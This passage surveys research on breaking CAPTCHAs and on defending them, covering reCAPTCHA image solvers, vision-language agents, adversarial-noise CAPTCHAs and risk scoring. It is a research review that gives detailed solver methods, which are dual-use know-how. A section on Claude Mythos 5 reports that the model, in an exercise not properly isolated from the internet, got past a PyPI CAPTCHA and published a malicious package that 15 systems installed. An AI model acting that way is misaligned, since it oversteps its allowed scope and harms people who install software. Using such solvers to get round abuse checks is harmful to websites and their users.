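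The solver's generality matters more than its success rate on any single test. Motoyama and colleagues had concluded that websites had the advantage because they could change a test and quickly make an expensive solver worthless. When two websites changed their tests during the work of Bursztein and colleagues, however, the solver had to be retrained on the new letters but not redesigned. Its success rate went from 22.7% to 22.3% after Google distorted its letters more aggressively, and rose to 55.2% after Baidu switched to hollow letters. *A simple generic attack on text captchas* reports similar results for another general solver, with success rates of 5% to 77% on schemes from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Amazon and others.

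To find out how much designers could gain by pushing the letters closer together, Bursztein and colleagues produced 16,000 six-letter CAPTCHAs with eight degrees of overlap and gave them both to the solver and to people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Overlap alone could bring the solver's success rate close to zero, but by then people were reading fewer than 20% of the CAPTCHAs correctly, which left very little room for a text CAPTCHA that could stop programs and still be readable.

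### A checkbox and photographs

*Are you a robot?* (Shet, December 2014) cited the 99.8% result as evidence that distorted text was no longer a dependable test on its own, and introduced a replacement. The visitor ticks a box labelled "I'm not a robot", and Google's risk scoring decides whether that is enough. If the score is inconclusive, the visitor gets a puzzle. In one of the new puzzles, visitors selected all the photographs that matched a clue, such as cats or turkeys, which is easier on a phone than typing a warped word.

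Using photographs did not make CAPTCHAs secure. In 2008, Golle broke Asirra, which asked users to tell cats from dogs. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHA v2 and its users, points out that researchers had broken the leading image CAPTCHAs four years before Google adopted the idea.

### How Sivakorn and colleagues solved the image challenges

Golle trained a classifier specifically for Asirra, but by 2016 an attacker could use classifiers that others had built for other purposes. In *I Am Robot*, Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis built a program from image-labelling services, free software and Google's own reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture on the web.

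A reCAPTCHA image challenge at that time contained a sample picture, nine candidate pictures and usually a one-word hint such as "wine". The program first collected labels for every picture. For one photograph of a wine glass, the Clarifai service returned "red wine", "merlot" and "glassware", among others. The free program Caffe returned "wine" too, but also "punching bag" and "table lamp". Such mistakes often did not matter, because one good label could be enough.

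Next, the program compared the labels with the hint. If a label matched, the picture went into a "select" group. If a label instead matched another hint that the researchers had seen in earlier challenges, such as "soup" or "cat", the picture went into a "discard" group. The program left the remaining pictures undecided.

The program then chose which pictures to submit, adding the best of the undecided ones if the "select" group had too few. It could pick those that shared the most labels with the sample, or use a second classifier that had learned which labels tend to go with which hints and could therefore connect "cabernet" with "wine". In a simulation on 700 collected challenges, the second classifier raised the success rate of the Clarifai version from 61.2% to 66.6%.

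The program also compared each picture with 3,000 that the researchers had labelled by hand, because reCAPTCHA often reused pictures. Ten kinds of content, most of them food, accounted for over 91% of the challenges. Zhu and colleagues had warned in 2010 that small, fixed sets of objects make an image CAPTCHA easy to learn.

### Wrong selections that cost nothing

Sivakorn and colleagues solved challenges by hand and made deliberate mistakes to test how strictly reCAPTCHA graded answers. A visitor who selected every correct picture and one wrong one still passed. A visitor who missed one correct picture also passed, provided that there were more than two correct pictures and the visitor selected no wrong ones.

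About 74% of the challenges had exactly two correct pictures, so the researchers made the program always select three, which usually gave it an extra guess. In the simulation, Clarifai's labels led to exactly the right set in 40.2% of challenges, but the program passed up to 61.2% under the lenient rules, so a good part of its success came from the grading rather than from recognition.

Here the program could make a wrong guess and still pass, but only because it recognised the other pictures correctly. Google stopped allowing this after the researchers reported it.

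### What the attack achieved

Against the live service, the program passed 70.78% of 2,235 challenges, taking about 19 seconds each. It did better than in the simulation partly because it had already seen many of the pictures.

Facebook used a similar test for people who sent suspicious links, with 12 candidate pictures, of which five to seven were often correct. The larger number of possible answers makes random guessing much harder, but the program passed 83.5% of 200 challenges. Facebook's pictures were sharper than reCAPTCHA's, and the wrong options were unrelated to the right ones. In reCAPTCHA, all nine candidates might be food, so the program had to tell one dish from another.

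The researchers also ran the program without any online service, at almost no cost, using only free software, their labelled pictures and an ordinary computer. It still passed 41.57% of the reCAPTCHA challenges, taking about 21 seconds on each.

For comparison, they sent the 700 collected challenges to a commercial solving service that charged $2 per thousand. Its workers passed 321, or 46%, and let another 88 time out. The program with Clarifai's labels passed about two thirds of the same challenges in simulation. The workers might have improved with practice, but this was the first time in this history that software clearly outperformed cheap labour on a leading CAPTCHA.

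In 2010, somebody had to pay for a solver that worked on only one CAPTCHA. Attackers could later use software that Clarifai and the makers of Caffe had developed for photo collections, search and research, so they did not bear the cost of developing it. If a website replaced the pictures of wine with pictures of bicycles, the same software would recognise those too.

Google still showed suspicious visitors hard two-word text puzzles, although programs could read them. Sivakorn and colleagues inferred that these puzzles were meant to slow down paid workers, who find them harder than software does. They also found that an attacker could influence reCAPTCHA's risk score, and Google changed the scoring after their report.

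### Later solvers for reCAPTCHA v2

Google then made its image challenges harder, and labelling whole pictures stopped working well. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) reports poor results for classifiers and online recognition services against the updated challenges, and suggests that Google was adding adversarial noise.

The paper's own solver used an object detector, which, unlike a classifier, lists the objects in a picture and where each one is. This suits challenges that cut one photograph into squares, where each square may show only part of a bus. The solver passed 83.25% of challenges in about 20 seconds each, so within a few years attackers had more than made up for Google's changes.

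Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, used YOLO, a widely available family of object detection models, and passed every CAPTCHA they attempted. They compare this 100% success rate with 68% to 71% in earlier work. The program always got through eventually, but it may have picked some wrong squares first, because reCAPTCHA can give a visitor several challenges before letting them through.

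Plesner and colleagues also found no significant difference between the number of challenges that bots and people needed to pass. The 2003 definition depends on a gap between people and programs, and for these pictures the gap had closed. They also found evidence that reCAPTCHA v2 relied heavily on cookies and browser history, which suggests that the photographs no longer helped much to distinguish people from bots.

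### Vision-language models and newer puzzles

Websites now use many puzzles that require more than recognition, such as turning a picture until it is upright, sliding a piece into a gap, or clicking several icons in the right order. In principle, a vision-language model can attempt any of these from the instructions alone. A web agent, which is a program that uses such a model to operate a browser, can also do the clicking and dragging.

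In *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested agents and people on 225 CAPTCHAs of 20 types. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) compared general models with models trained specifically on CAPTCHAs. In *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, Pogorelec (2026) reports on a study at Bern University of Applied Sciences that used puzzles from real websites. The table lists their results alongside those of older tests. The puzzles differ from row to row, so the rows don't form a trend.

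| Puzzles | Software | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest reCAPTCHA text | 99.8% | – | Goodfellow and colleagues |
| reCAPTCHA v2 images | 85% | 81% | *Dazed & Confused* |
| 20 newer types | 40.0% (best agent, using OpenAI's o3) | 93.3% | Luo and colleagues |
| Mixed interactive types | 56.8% (GPT-5.4), 59.9% (Gemini 3 Flash), 84.2% (specially trained model) | – | *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* |
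| Turning a picture, 10 puzzles | 1 (GPT-4o), 1 (Grok), 7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 10 (short script) | – | Pogorelec |

People did far better than the agents on the newer types in May 2025, but worse than the bot on reCAPTCHA's photographs. *CAPTURE* (2025) tested 11 vision-language models on 25 kinds of CAPTCHA from 31 vendors. A two-stage method improved the models' results considerably, but they remained less accurate than people.

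The 84.2% score is probably more relevant to security than the scores of the general models. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, achieved it after the researchers trained it on worked examples of CAPTCHA solving; before that, it scored only 39.3%. Someone who wants ten thousand accounts has a good reason to do this training, and a benchmark of models without it will underestimate what that person can do.

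The strongest general models are also improving. *HLL* (2026) tested agents on ten kinds of task, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average success rate, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Several models were perfect or nearly perfect at typing out text, but clicking icons in order and restoring tiles were much harder on average. Even Claude Opus 4.6 made some errors on ordered icons and board-rearrangement puzzles. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these scores are already a little out of date.

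### Seeing the answer without being able to give it

The Bern study suggests some reasons why models fail. In one puzzle, the visitor has to click the only ring with a gap. The models mostly failed, but their explanations were often right. One correctly described the target as a cyan ring in the lower central area, but its coordinates were not accurate enough to click it. In another puzzle, Grok identified the insects in a grid of nine pictures but gave the wrong square numbers, once answering "10" although there were only nine squares. With its reasoning mode on, its performance on the same pictures went from near-useless to nearly perfect.

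The turning puzzle has only eight possible answers, so a random guess is right about one time in eight, and GPT-4o and Grok did no better. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 67 seconds for each puzzle. The researchers' script solved each in 0.006 seconds, using decades-old methods for detecting circles and matching patterns.

The researchers then let the models call the script and pass on its answer. GPT-4o and Grok did so and got everything right. Gemini sometimes rejected the script's answer and lost a fifth of its score. On one slightly crooked puzzle, the best fit was a rotation of about 129 degrees, but the website accepted only steps of 45 degrees. The script correctly proposed 135 degrees, but Gemini rejected this because the picture still looked slightly crooked.

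Ten puzzles are too few to rank the models, but they show that a puzzle can be insecure even when a general model scores poorly on it. Designers of CAPTCHAs meant to stop vision-language models also have to consider short programs written for a single puzzle, as designers did in 2008.

In *CaptchaAgent*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) addressed the same weakness by improving the solver. A model that goes straight from a screenshot to a click can fail because of one missed object or one wrong count. Their system first writes down which objects are present, what they look like and how they are arranged, and then decides what to do. On one set of puzzles, this raised the average success rate by 9 to 12 percentage points over an earlier solver. The written descriptions also show that the remaining errors arise mainly in exact counting, judging continuous positions and angles, and carrying out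 steps in order. The researchers suggest that designers build new CAPTCHAs around these tasks. That may work for a while, but it also shows anyone developing a solver which tasks to train it on.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the odd animal out

In September 2026, news sites reported that Claude Mythos 5, one of the most capable AI models, could not get past a CAPTCHA. The reports were based on a transcript that Anthropic, the model's developer, had published after a serious incident. During a security exercise that was meant to be cut off from the internet but was not, the model tried to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an account to do this, and the registration page had a CAPTCHA.

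According to Dellinger's *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs* (2026), the data scientist Colin Fraser went through the transcript of more than 1,000 pages and found the passages. InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), an article in Ukrainian, reports that the model spent hundreds of pages on the problem. It read a text CAPTCHA easily, but when it then had to pick the odd animal out of a set of pictures, it went back and forth over nearly identical crocodiles and a possible cat among gorillas. Even after it learned to solve these puzzles, its reasoning often took more than two minutes, by which time the challenge had expired.

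Some of the headlines were exaggerated. The CAPTCHA only delayed the model. According to Anthropic's account, the model registered and then published three versions of the package, which 15 systems installed.

Still, the delay would matter to an ordinary attacker. Hundreds of pages of reasoning from a leading model almost certainly cost more than a quarter of a cent, the price of a correct answer from a person in 2010. A CAPTCHA this expensive to solve would deter an attacker who wants ten thousand accounts, but not an agent that needs only one and can take hours to get it.

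The episode is also a single run of one model on one website. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, compared it with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. "It's hard to know what to believe right now," he wrote. The two reports need not conflict, since the Bern results show how much performance can vary between models and puzzles, and the game may not have had the same time limits.

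### Why operators turned to risk scoring

Once programs could solve the puzzles, harder puzzles mostly inconvenienced people. Risk scoring could avoid this problem because it didn't have to involve a puzzle. Shet wrote that Google's system considered the visitor's entire engagement with the CAPTCHA, "before, during, and after". The Next Web's *Google's security AI is now so smart it doesn't need to ask* (2017) reported that Google would no longer require most visitors even to tick a box.

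Bursztein and colleagues saw two advantages in this. A website can give trusted visitors an easier test and suspicious ones a harder test. The score also adds evidence that does not depend on the puzzle's difficulty, so a bot that reads every word perfectly may still be detected by its behavior.

The evidence that risk scoring works comes largely from the companies that provide it. Shet reported that in one week more than 60% of the reCAPTCHA traffic on WordPress and more than 80% on the games shop Humble Bundle got the version with no puzzle. These figures measure convenience, but not how many of the visitors were bots or how many people the system wrongly treated as suspicious. A provider can raise them by becoming less strict, so they mean little without an independent count of both kinds of error.

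### What it costs in privacy and access

Risk scores are based on data about visitors. Sivakorn and colleagues explain that Google could use its tracking cookies to connect a reCAPTCHA request with a visitor's earlier use of Google services, even if the visitor was not logged in. This makes it harder for a bot to pass as a person with an ordinary history, but a website that uses such a defence can also add to what Google learns about its visitors. The webcam gesture check that Google was testing in July 2026 would involve even more personal data.

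People who avoid tracking are also likely to get more puzzles and harder ones, because a browser with no cookies or history looks more like a new bot. People no longer have an advantage over machines on these puzzles, which are hardest for anyone with poor eyesight. Google offers an audio version, but it requires the user to hear well. Bursztein and colleagues noted that many proposed replacements fail because a fair test must be one that any person can pass. A test of English comprehension, for example, would exclude much of the world.

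Risk scoring may also concentrate power. Bursztein and colleagues thought that only large providers had enough users and knowledge of network behaviour to do it well. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which stood to benefit if websites believed this, but the reasoning is plausible. A small forum has too few visitors to establish what normal behaviour looks like, so it has to rely on a company with billions of users.

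### Credentials in place of tests

A website can also ask a trusted third party to vouch for visitors instead of testing them. Sivakorn and colleagues describe a 2009 proposal by Jakobsson in which people open an account with the third party and tie it to something hard to obtain in large numbers, such as a bank account, a phone number or a postal address. The third party then confirms to other websites that it recognises the visitor's machine. An attacker would need a new phone number or bank account for each identity, which costs far more than solving a puzzle.

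Sivakorn and colleagues similarly suggested that reCAPTCHA could accept requests only from people logged in to a Google account. They recognised that this would shut out anyone in a private browsing window. As a compromise, Google could give such visitors the hardest challenges and strictly limit their number.

Device credentials apply the same idea to hardware. A phone's maker can use a cryptographic signature to confirm that a request comes from a genuine device, and a well-designed scheme can do this without telling the website which device it is, which would reveal less than a browsing history. However, it excludes people whose devices are too old or unusual for any maker to vouch for, and it gives makers some control over who can use the web. An attacker can also buy phones and automate them, so the scheme does not prove that a person is present and, like the original CAPTCHA, mainly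 makes each account more expensive.

Agent credentials would help websites admit the AI agents that many people now use to shop or book for them, while blocking spammers. An agent that signs its requests can identify the company that runs it, so a website can decide whether to admit the agent based on the company's reputation, without checking for a human user. Credentials would not stop bots that pretend to be people, because those bots have no reason to sign their requests.

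Some websites cannot use any of these methods. The puzzles in the Bern study came from websites whose visitors switch off JavaScript, the language that lets a page run programs in the browser, to avoid being tracked. Pogorelec points out that without JavaScript, a website cannot observe mouse movements or time clicks. It has to rely on the puzzle alone, and a laptop could solve about 160 of the study's puzzles a second.

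## Adversarial noise as a defence for CAPTCHAs

A website that has to rely on a puzzle alone needs pictures that people can recognise and programs can't. Adversarial examples fit that description, and researchers began to build CAPTCHAs from them in 2016. The noise in an adversarial CAPTCHA leads an automated solver to a wrong answer, so the same weakness that leaves a website's image filter open to attack also helps to keep bots out.

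Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2016) presented an early detailed design, DeepCAPTCHA, in *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!* In the journal version (2017), they credit Sivakorn and colleagues, who had solved reCAPTCHA's photo challenges, with independently suggesting the general idea.

A website that adds adversarial noise to its CAPTCHAs has some advantages over someone who attacks a filter. It can choose any picture, and the noise can be visible as long as people still recognise the picture. But the website has to show the picture first, and the bot's owner can then clean it, try a different model or retrain the old one on examples of the noise. A website's filter, by contrast, has to classify an altered upload with whatever model is already running.

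### Why existing noise was too easy to remove

Osadchy and colleagues first altered 1,000 photographs from ImageNet using two known methods, the fast gradient sign method and the slow search that Szegedy and colleagues had used to find small changes. They then cleaned the altered pictures with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in the five-by-five square around it. The filter removes stray bright or dark pixels but mostly preserves the outlines of objects. The table compares both methods with the one they developed for DeepCAPTCHA.

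| Method | Time per picture | Pictures that fooled the network | True label restored by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow search | 121 s | 85.2% | 16.2% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.33 s | 97.8% | 60.81% |
| DeepCAPTCHA | 1.01 s | 100% | 0% |

The researchers wanted bots to succeed at most 1.5% of the time, and both older methods missed this target by a wide margin. The fast method's noise was weak and fairly uniform across the picture, like scattered specks, which median filters remove well. It also tended to push a picture into a neighbouring class, for instance from "hand held computer" to "cellular telephone". A bot that makes this mistake may still pick the right answer.

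Adversarial noise protected handwritten digits even less. MNIST digits are white on black, so any grey is probably noise. Turning every pixel either fully black or fully white cancelled the noise from the slow search in 95% of digits and the noise from the fast method in 97.6%. Osadchy and colleagues concluded that CAPTCHAs of this kind need colour photographs of varied objects.

### How DeepCAPTCHA makes noise that survives a filter

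The program starts with a photograph whose class it knows and adds noise in a loop:

1. It picks a wrong class at random.
2. It changes every pixel value by a small step that makes the network favour the wrong class, and repeats this until the network gives that class with at least 80% confidence.
3. It applies the median filter to the result and classifies the filtered picture.
4. If the network gives the true class again, the program increases the step size and goes back to step 2. Otherwise it stops.

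Each change in step 2 has the form

I ← I − ε · sign(∇<sub>I</sub> J(W, I, C<sub>d</sub>))

Here I is the picture, ε the step size, W the network's parameters and C<sub>d</sub> the wrong class. J measures how far the network's output is from that class. DeepCAPTCHA subtracts its step to move towards C<sub>d</sub>, whereas the fast gradient sign method adds its step to move away from the correct label.

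After filtering, the network can give the picture any wrong label, not just the chosen one. In the paper's example, the network recognised a Shetland sheepdog with 67% confidence. It labelled the picture "tandem bicycle" with 98% confidence after the program added noise, and "chainlink fence" with 15% confidence after filtering.

The median filter scores 0% in the table because the program keeps strengthening the noise until that filter fails. Six other filters are a fairer test, and none of them restored more than 0.3% of the pictures.

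The method was still too slow, taking about a second to generate one challenge on a desktop computer with a graphics card, when the researchers wanted possibly millions per second. A website could prepare pictures in advance, but a large site would still need a lot of hardware.

### The challenge and its answer key

The visitor sees one noisy picture and a set of clean ones, and clicks the clean picture that shows the same kind of object. None of the clean pictures shows the wrong class that the noise is designed to produce. A bot that classifies a noisy picture of a sheepdog as "tandem bicycle" therefore finds no bicycle to click and has to guess.

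DeepCAPTCHA needs a constant supply of new photographs, because an attacker could reuse the answer to any repeated picture. Osadchy and colleagues proposed taking them from social networks and similar sources, using each one once and deleting the original. These photographs have no labels, so the website's own network classifies each clean original, and the program uses the picture only if the classification's confidence score is high enough.

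The answer key therefore comes from a classifier that the noise can fool. The classifier labels each picture before the program adds noise, but it can still be wrong. The network in the prototype labelled only 55.2% of unaltered test photographs correctly. Requiring high confidence would screen out many of its errors, but each remaining error would make the CAPTCHA reject a visitor's correct answer. The researchers' study with people provides little evidence of how often this would happen, because the prototype used ImageNet photographs, which already have labels.

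### How many people and bots would pass

Osadchy and colleagues recruited 472 participants through the crowdsourcing site Microworkers and gave each of them ten challenges, with 8, 12, 16 or 20 pictures to choose from. A single challenge with 12 pictures would let a guessing bot pass one time in 12, so they proposed requiring two in a row:

bot: (1/12)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.7%  people: 0.8667<sup>2</sup> ≈ 75.1%

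The table gives the same calculation for each number of pictures.

| Pictures to choose from | People who pass one challenge | People who pass two | Guessing bots that pass two | Average time for two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.18% | 79.5% | 1.56% | 12.1 s |
| 12 | 86.67% | 75.1% | 0.69% | 15.3 s |
| 16 | 79.98% | 64.0% | 0.39% | 16.7 s |
| 20 | 74.37% | 55.3% | 0.25% | 19.3 s |

The researchers chose 12 pictures because with eight, a guessing bot would succeed slightly more often than the 1.5% limit allows. That limit is partly subjective, since they found published limits ranging from 0.6% to about 5%. Meeting it means that about four more in every hundred honest visitors fail the test.

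The 75.1% figure holds only if a person's two results are independent. If some people find these puzzles harder than others, failures would cluster in the same people, and slightly more than 75.1% would pass both. The data also exclude 182 of the 4,720 answers because the participants who gave them were very slow or got almost everything wrong. Counting these answers as failures would lower the overall success rate from 82.6% to 79.4%.

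Either way, roughly one visitor in four would fail at the first attempt. Asirra had rejected one in 250.

### What the security claim assumes

The 0.7% figure holds only if a bot can do no better than guess. Osadchy and colleagues assume that the attacker fully knows the network and the algorithm, has every challenge the website has shown, can use any other machine learning tool, and lacks only the original photographs. The photographs must be too new for a search engine to have indexed them, because Sivakorn and colleagues had already used Google's reverse image search against reCAPTCHA.

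The claim also depends on which classifiers exist. Some types were known to resist adversarial examples better, but nobody could train them to distinguish 1,000 classes, and the researchers accepted that a major breakthrough could change this. To test whether the same noise would fool other available classifiers, they made 1,000 adversarial images to fool one network and ran them through four other classifiers. The accuracy of three deep networks fell from between 56% and 61% on the clean photographs to at most 0.1% on the adversarial images. The accuracy of the fourth classifier, a support vector machine, fell from 24% to 0.5%.

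Those are large drops, but all the classifiers were trained on the same ImageNet photographs as the target, which makes it easier for the noise to transfer. The tests were also harder for a bot than the CAPTCHA is, because a classifier succeeded only if it ranked the true class first among 1,000. A bot solving the CAPTCHA can ignore every class that isn't on the screen and click the picture whose class scores highest among the 12. The noise may not have pushed the true class below the other 11.

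An attacker might also subtract the noise. Osadchy and colleagues calculated the noise that makes a classifier label a lion as a rooster for many lion photographs, then subtracted it from other altered lion photographs. The classifier then recognised the lion in only 3 of 1,200 cases, because the noise depends on the photograph and lions look different from one photograph to the next. The same attack worked on all 200 handwritten 1s that they had altered to be classified as 2s.

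Retraining was more successful. The researchers trained the network on 2,000 new adversarial pictures in each of five rounds. On pictures from earlier rounds, its error rate fell to 92.3% on average and to 87% at best. An attacker with the best of these networks would identify 13% of the older pictures, almost nine times the limit for a bot. Newly made pictures still fooled every network.

The website would therefore have to keep retraining its network and generating new noise. Osadchy and colleagues thought this was feasible because the website already knows the right answers, while an attacker has to pay people to label the images. Their argument is sensible for 2017, but it depends on labels staying expensive for attackers. They also recognised that noise offers no protection against services that use people to solve CAPTCHAs.

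### Noise for text

Osadchy and colleagues had ruled out using black-and-white digits. In *Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2019) returned to them because many websites still used text CAPTCHAs and could add noise without redesigning their tests. They called their system aCAPTCHA.

Existing methods of adding adversarial noise had the same problem: simple image processing could undo most of the noise's effect. LeNet solved 95.87% of four-digit CAPTCHAs without noise and 0% with noise from one method. Smoothing the images and converting them to pure black and white raised its solve rate back to 94.15%.

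aCAPTCHA changes the picture as a whole rather than pixel by pixel. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, in which the coarse waves carry the basic shapes and the fine ones carry edges and detail. aCAPTCHA converts the picture to this form, alters only the fine waves and converts it back. Each wave extends across the whole picture, so the noise alters the edges of the digits, and filters cannot easily restore them. The researchers also stopped trying to hide the noise and aimed for as much as people would tolerate.

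The table gives solve rates on four digits. The last column shows the best rate after applying one of nine filters and then converting the image to black and white.

| Solver | No noise | aCAPTCHA noise | Noise, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 83.81% | 0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 87.51% | 0% | 0% |
| LeNet | 95.87% | 0.01% | 11.66% |
| NetInNet | 96.45% | 0% | 28.88% |
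| MaxoutNet | 95.29% | 0% | 38.52% |

Adversarial noise works almost perfectly against a solver that does nothing to counter it. A solver that cleans the images first passes at most 38.52% of the tests, far above the 1% at which Bursztein and colleagues counted a text scheme as broken. The length of the test still adds considerable protection. If the errors are independent, a solver with this score reads about 79% of single digits correctly, but gets all four right less than 40% of the time.

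Retraining helped the solver more than cleaning did. Training LeNet on adversarial pictures made against several networks raised its solve rate to between 21% and 28%, depending on the type of noise. When those networks included the one the website used to make the noise, the rate reached 39% to 49%. Shi and colleagues argued that real attackers would rarely know which network and method a website had chosen. But they published aCAPTCHA's source code and trained models, so an attacker who suspected a website of using the system could generate any number of pictures with known answers.

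The researchers expected photographs to be safer, because an attacker cannot reduce them to black and white without losing useful information. The network ResNet-50 recognised 63.8% of unaltered photographs, but only between 0.1% and 26.2% of those with noise designed to fool other networks. Filtering raised its best result on the noisy photographs to 33.1%. The researchers did not test retraining on photographs, which would have taken much more computing power.

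Most people could still solve CAPTCHAs with added noise. Of 125 volunteers, most of them young and using smartphones, 92.8% solved an ordinary four-digit CAPTCHA and 88.0% a noisy one. With photographic CAPTCHAs, the success rate stayed close to 80% at every level of noise. The volunteers solved the noisy photographic ones faster, in 12 to 15 seconds instead of 20, but they had all practised on the clean ones first.

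### Adapting the noise to the attacker

*Text Captcha Is Dead?* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2020) reports a large-scale deployment of a system called advCAPTCHA on a very large online platform. The researchers criticised some earlier schemes for requiring the designer to know the attackers' solver in advance, information that a real website seldom has.

advCAPTCHA tries to find out. It treats the solver as a black box, infers what model the attackers are using from the answers they give, and adjusts its noise to match. This reverses the substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues, with the website now training the substitute.

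Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) noted in *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples* that a website has to decide which visitors are bots before it can learn from the bots' answers. A website that can do this reliably already has good risk scoring and has less need of noise. Shao, Shi and colleagues also noted that solvers still recognised more than 30% of advCAPTCHA's pictures in its developers' own results. Even at that level, a deployed system that reduces bots' success may still be worth having, since attackers then need more attempts, which give risk scoring more data.

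### Robust Text CAPTCHAs

Shao and colleagues preferred noise that works without any information about the solver. Their program draws each character with most of its pixels from the right letter and some from a wrong one, so a faint second letter shows through. It then puts the result on a photograph and adds adversarial noise calculated to work even if the picture shifts or changes size. Such noise depends less on the details of one network and transfers better to others. LeNet, for example, recognised 61% of characters with noise from the fast gradient sign method and 5% with theirs.

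According to the abstract, solvers' success rate is below one in a million "in general". This claim needs care, because the figures for whole CAPTCHAs match the single-character success rate raised to the power of the number of characters. AlexNet read 7% of single characters, which gives 0.07<sup>4</sup>, or about 24 in a million, for four characters. With six characters, every solver in the main comparison falls below one in a million.

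The rates rise when the attacker responds. The table lists the best result for each response and what it implies for four characters.

| Attacker's response | Characters read | Four-character CAPTCHAs passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 0.002% |
| Blurring the picture | 17.7% | 0.1% |
| Training on self-made adversarial pictures | 17.7% | 0.1% |
| Training on 1,000 hand-labelled examples | 21.6% | 0.2% |

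Even 0.2% is a strong result, much better than aCAPTCHA's. But the test with hand-labelled examples favoured the website, because a thousand examples spread over 55 characters gave the solvers only about 18 of each, and the researchers then changed the backgrounds before testing. Several solvers learned their training pictures perfectly but did hardly better than chance on the new ones. VGG19 did no better than chance even on its training pictures, so its low score reflects failed training and can't be used to judge the noise. An attacker could cheaply buy a hundred times as many labels, but the researchers did not test a solver trained on that many.

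People read 91.25% of the four-character CAPTCHAs correctly in an average of 8.5 seconds, about as well as they read ordinary ones. They had the most trouble with the letter "l", which they often read as "i". Later designers have kept adjusting the method. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (2023) lists several variants, including one that changes an image's low-frequency components (its broad, gradual variations), which aCAPTCHA had left unchanged.

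### A solver that labels its own training pictures

Osadchy and colleagues relied on the attacker having to pay for labels. In *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, Salman and Bicakci (2026) tested what happens when a vision-language model supplies the labels.

Their solver combines two models. It first uses Plesner and colleagues' earlier YOLO image classifier, which takes about 4 milliseconds per picture. When the classifier's confidence is low, the picture goes to an open vision-language model, which takes 225 milliseconds. Every answer from the slower model also becomes a training example for the classifier. On Google's demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2, the solver passed all 100 sessions.

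Salman and Bicakci then tested adversarial noise as a defence for the website. They aimed the noise at the fast model and changed each pixel value by at most 4/255. The fast model's accuracy fell from 83.1% to zero, but the vision-language model's accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 75.0%.

Next they retrained the fast model on noisy pictures, using the vision-language model's answers as labels. The table shows the retrained model's accuracy on noisy pictures made to fool the original version, and the accuracy it would have reached with perfect labels.

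| Noisy training pictures | With the model's labels | With perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 442 | 27.8% | 32.6% |
| 1,794 | 57.0% | 66.8% |
| 10,790 | 65.0% | 71.0% |

A bot would collect 1,794 pictures in about 200 puzzles. The recovery reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 83% to about 73%. But the attacker didn't pay anyone for labels, and knowing the answers gave the website an advantage of only 5 to 10 percentage points.

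A website can respond to a retrained solver by making new noise against it. Salman and Bicakci simulated this for twelve monthly rounds, giving the website the solver's original model, training data and training procedure. The website used these to build its own copy of the solver and made each month's noise against the copy. The solver lost accuracy every month and, after retraining, recovered to between 60% and 64% on average.

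Mistakes in the labels helped the solver here. The vision-language model labelled only about 70% of the noisy training pictures correctly, and the website could not reproduce its errors. The solver therefore came to differ from the website's copy of it, and noise made against the copy transferred less well. Before each month's retraining, a solver trained on these faulty labels averaged 58.2% on the new noise. A solver trained on perfect labels, which the website could copy almost exactly, averaged 28.4%. Sending uncertain pictures to the vision-language model raised the first solver's average to 70.2%.

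These results come from simulations on single pictures and do not convert directly into a solve rate. The model in the experiment had to name the right class, while solving a reCAPTCHA puzzle only requires deciding whether each picture shows a given object, such as a bus. The simulated defence was also weaker than it could have been. The website made only changes that people would barely notice, although a CAPTCHA can use much stronger noise, and it did not target the vision-language model.

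There is some evidence of the same pattern outside simulations. In the 2021 study, the researchers who suspected Google of adding noise to reCAPTCHA pictures also trained their object detector on such pictures. According to Salman and Bicakci, the detector then found 73% of the objects in them.

### Aiming at the vision-language model

A website might do better by attacking the model that supplies the labels. Many vision-language models process pictures with an openly available encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes noise designed against such an encoder alone. This takes less computation than attacking the whole model, and the noise can mislead any system that uses the same encoder. Nie and colleagues misled commercial models in a similar way, with somewhat stronger noise. The results of Salman and Bicakci therefore show that noise aimed at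 one kind of model can fail against another, but not that vision-language models are immune.

Cruder interference can also hinder solvers. Salman and Bicakci report that the performance of Halligan, an earlier solver built on GPT-4o, fell by 15 to 50 percentage points when its developers added distractions such as random noise and advertising banners. A website can add these without calculating gradients, much as advertisers on Chinese social media used specks and stickers to get past filters.

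The website would still have to choose its noise first, and an attacker can then switch to a model with a different encoder or buy a few thousand labels from human workers to retrain the current one. Noise that misleads several encoders usually has to be stronger, which makes the puzzle harder for people. The defence would probably work best against operators of ready-made AI agents, who cannot easily retrain the model they use.

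### Illusions and other tricks of perception

Some designers now look for things that people see and models generally don't, rather than trying to mislead a particular model. *IllusionCAPTCHA* (2025) hides its content in visual illusions. An initial study in the paper found that puzzles requiring reasoning were hard for AI but also frustrated people. The paper reports that the illusions are easier for people than reasoning puzzles and still hard for AI models.

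Reasoning puzzles have not stayed safe. *VIPER Strike* (2026) presents a solver built specifically for them. It also cites Mi-CAPTCHA (2025), another perception-based scheme, which uses Mooney images. These are photographs reduced to patches of pure black and white, in which people can often still make out a face or an object.

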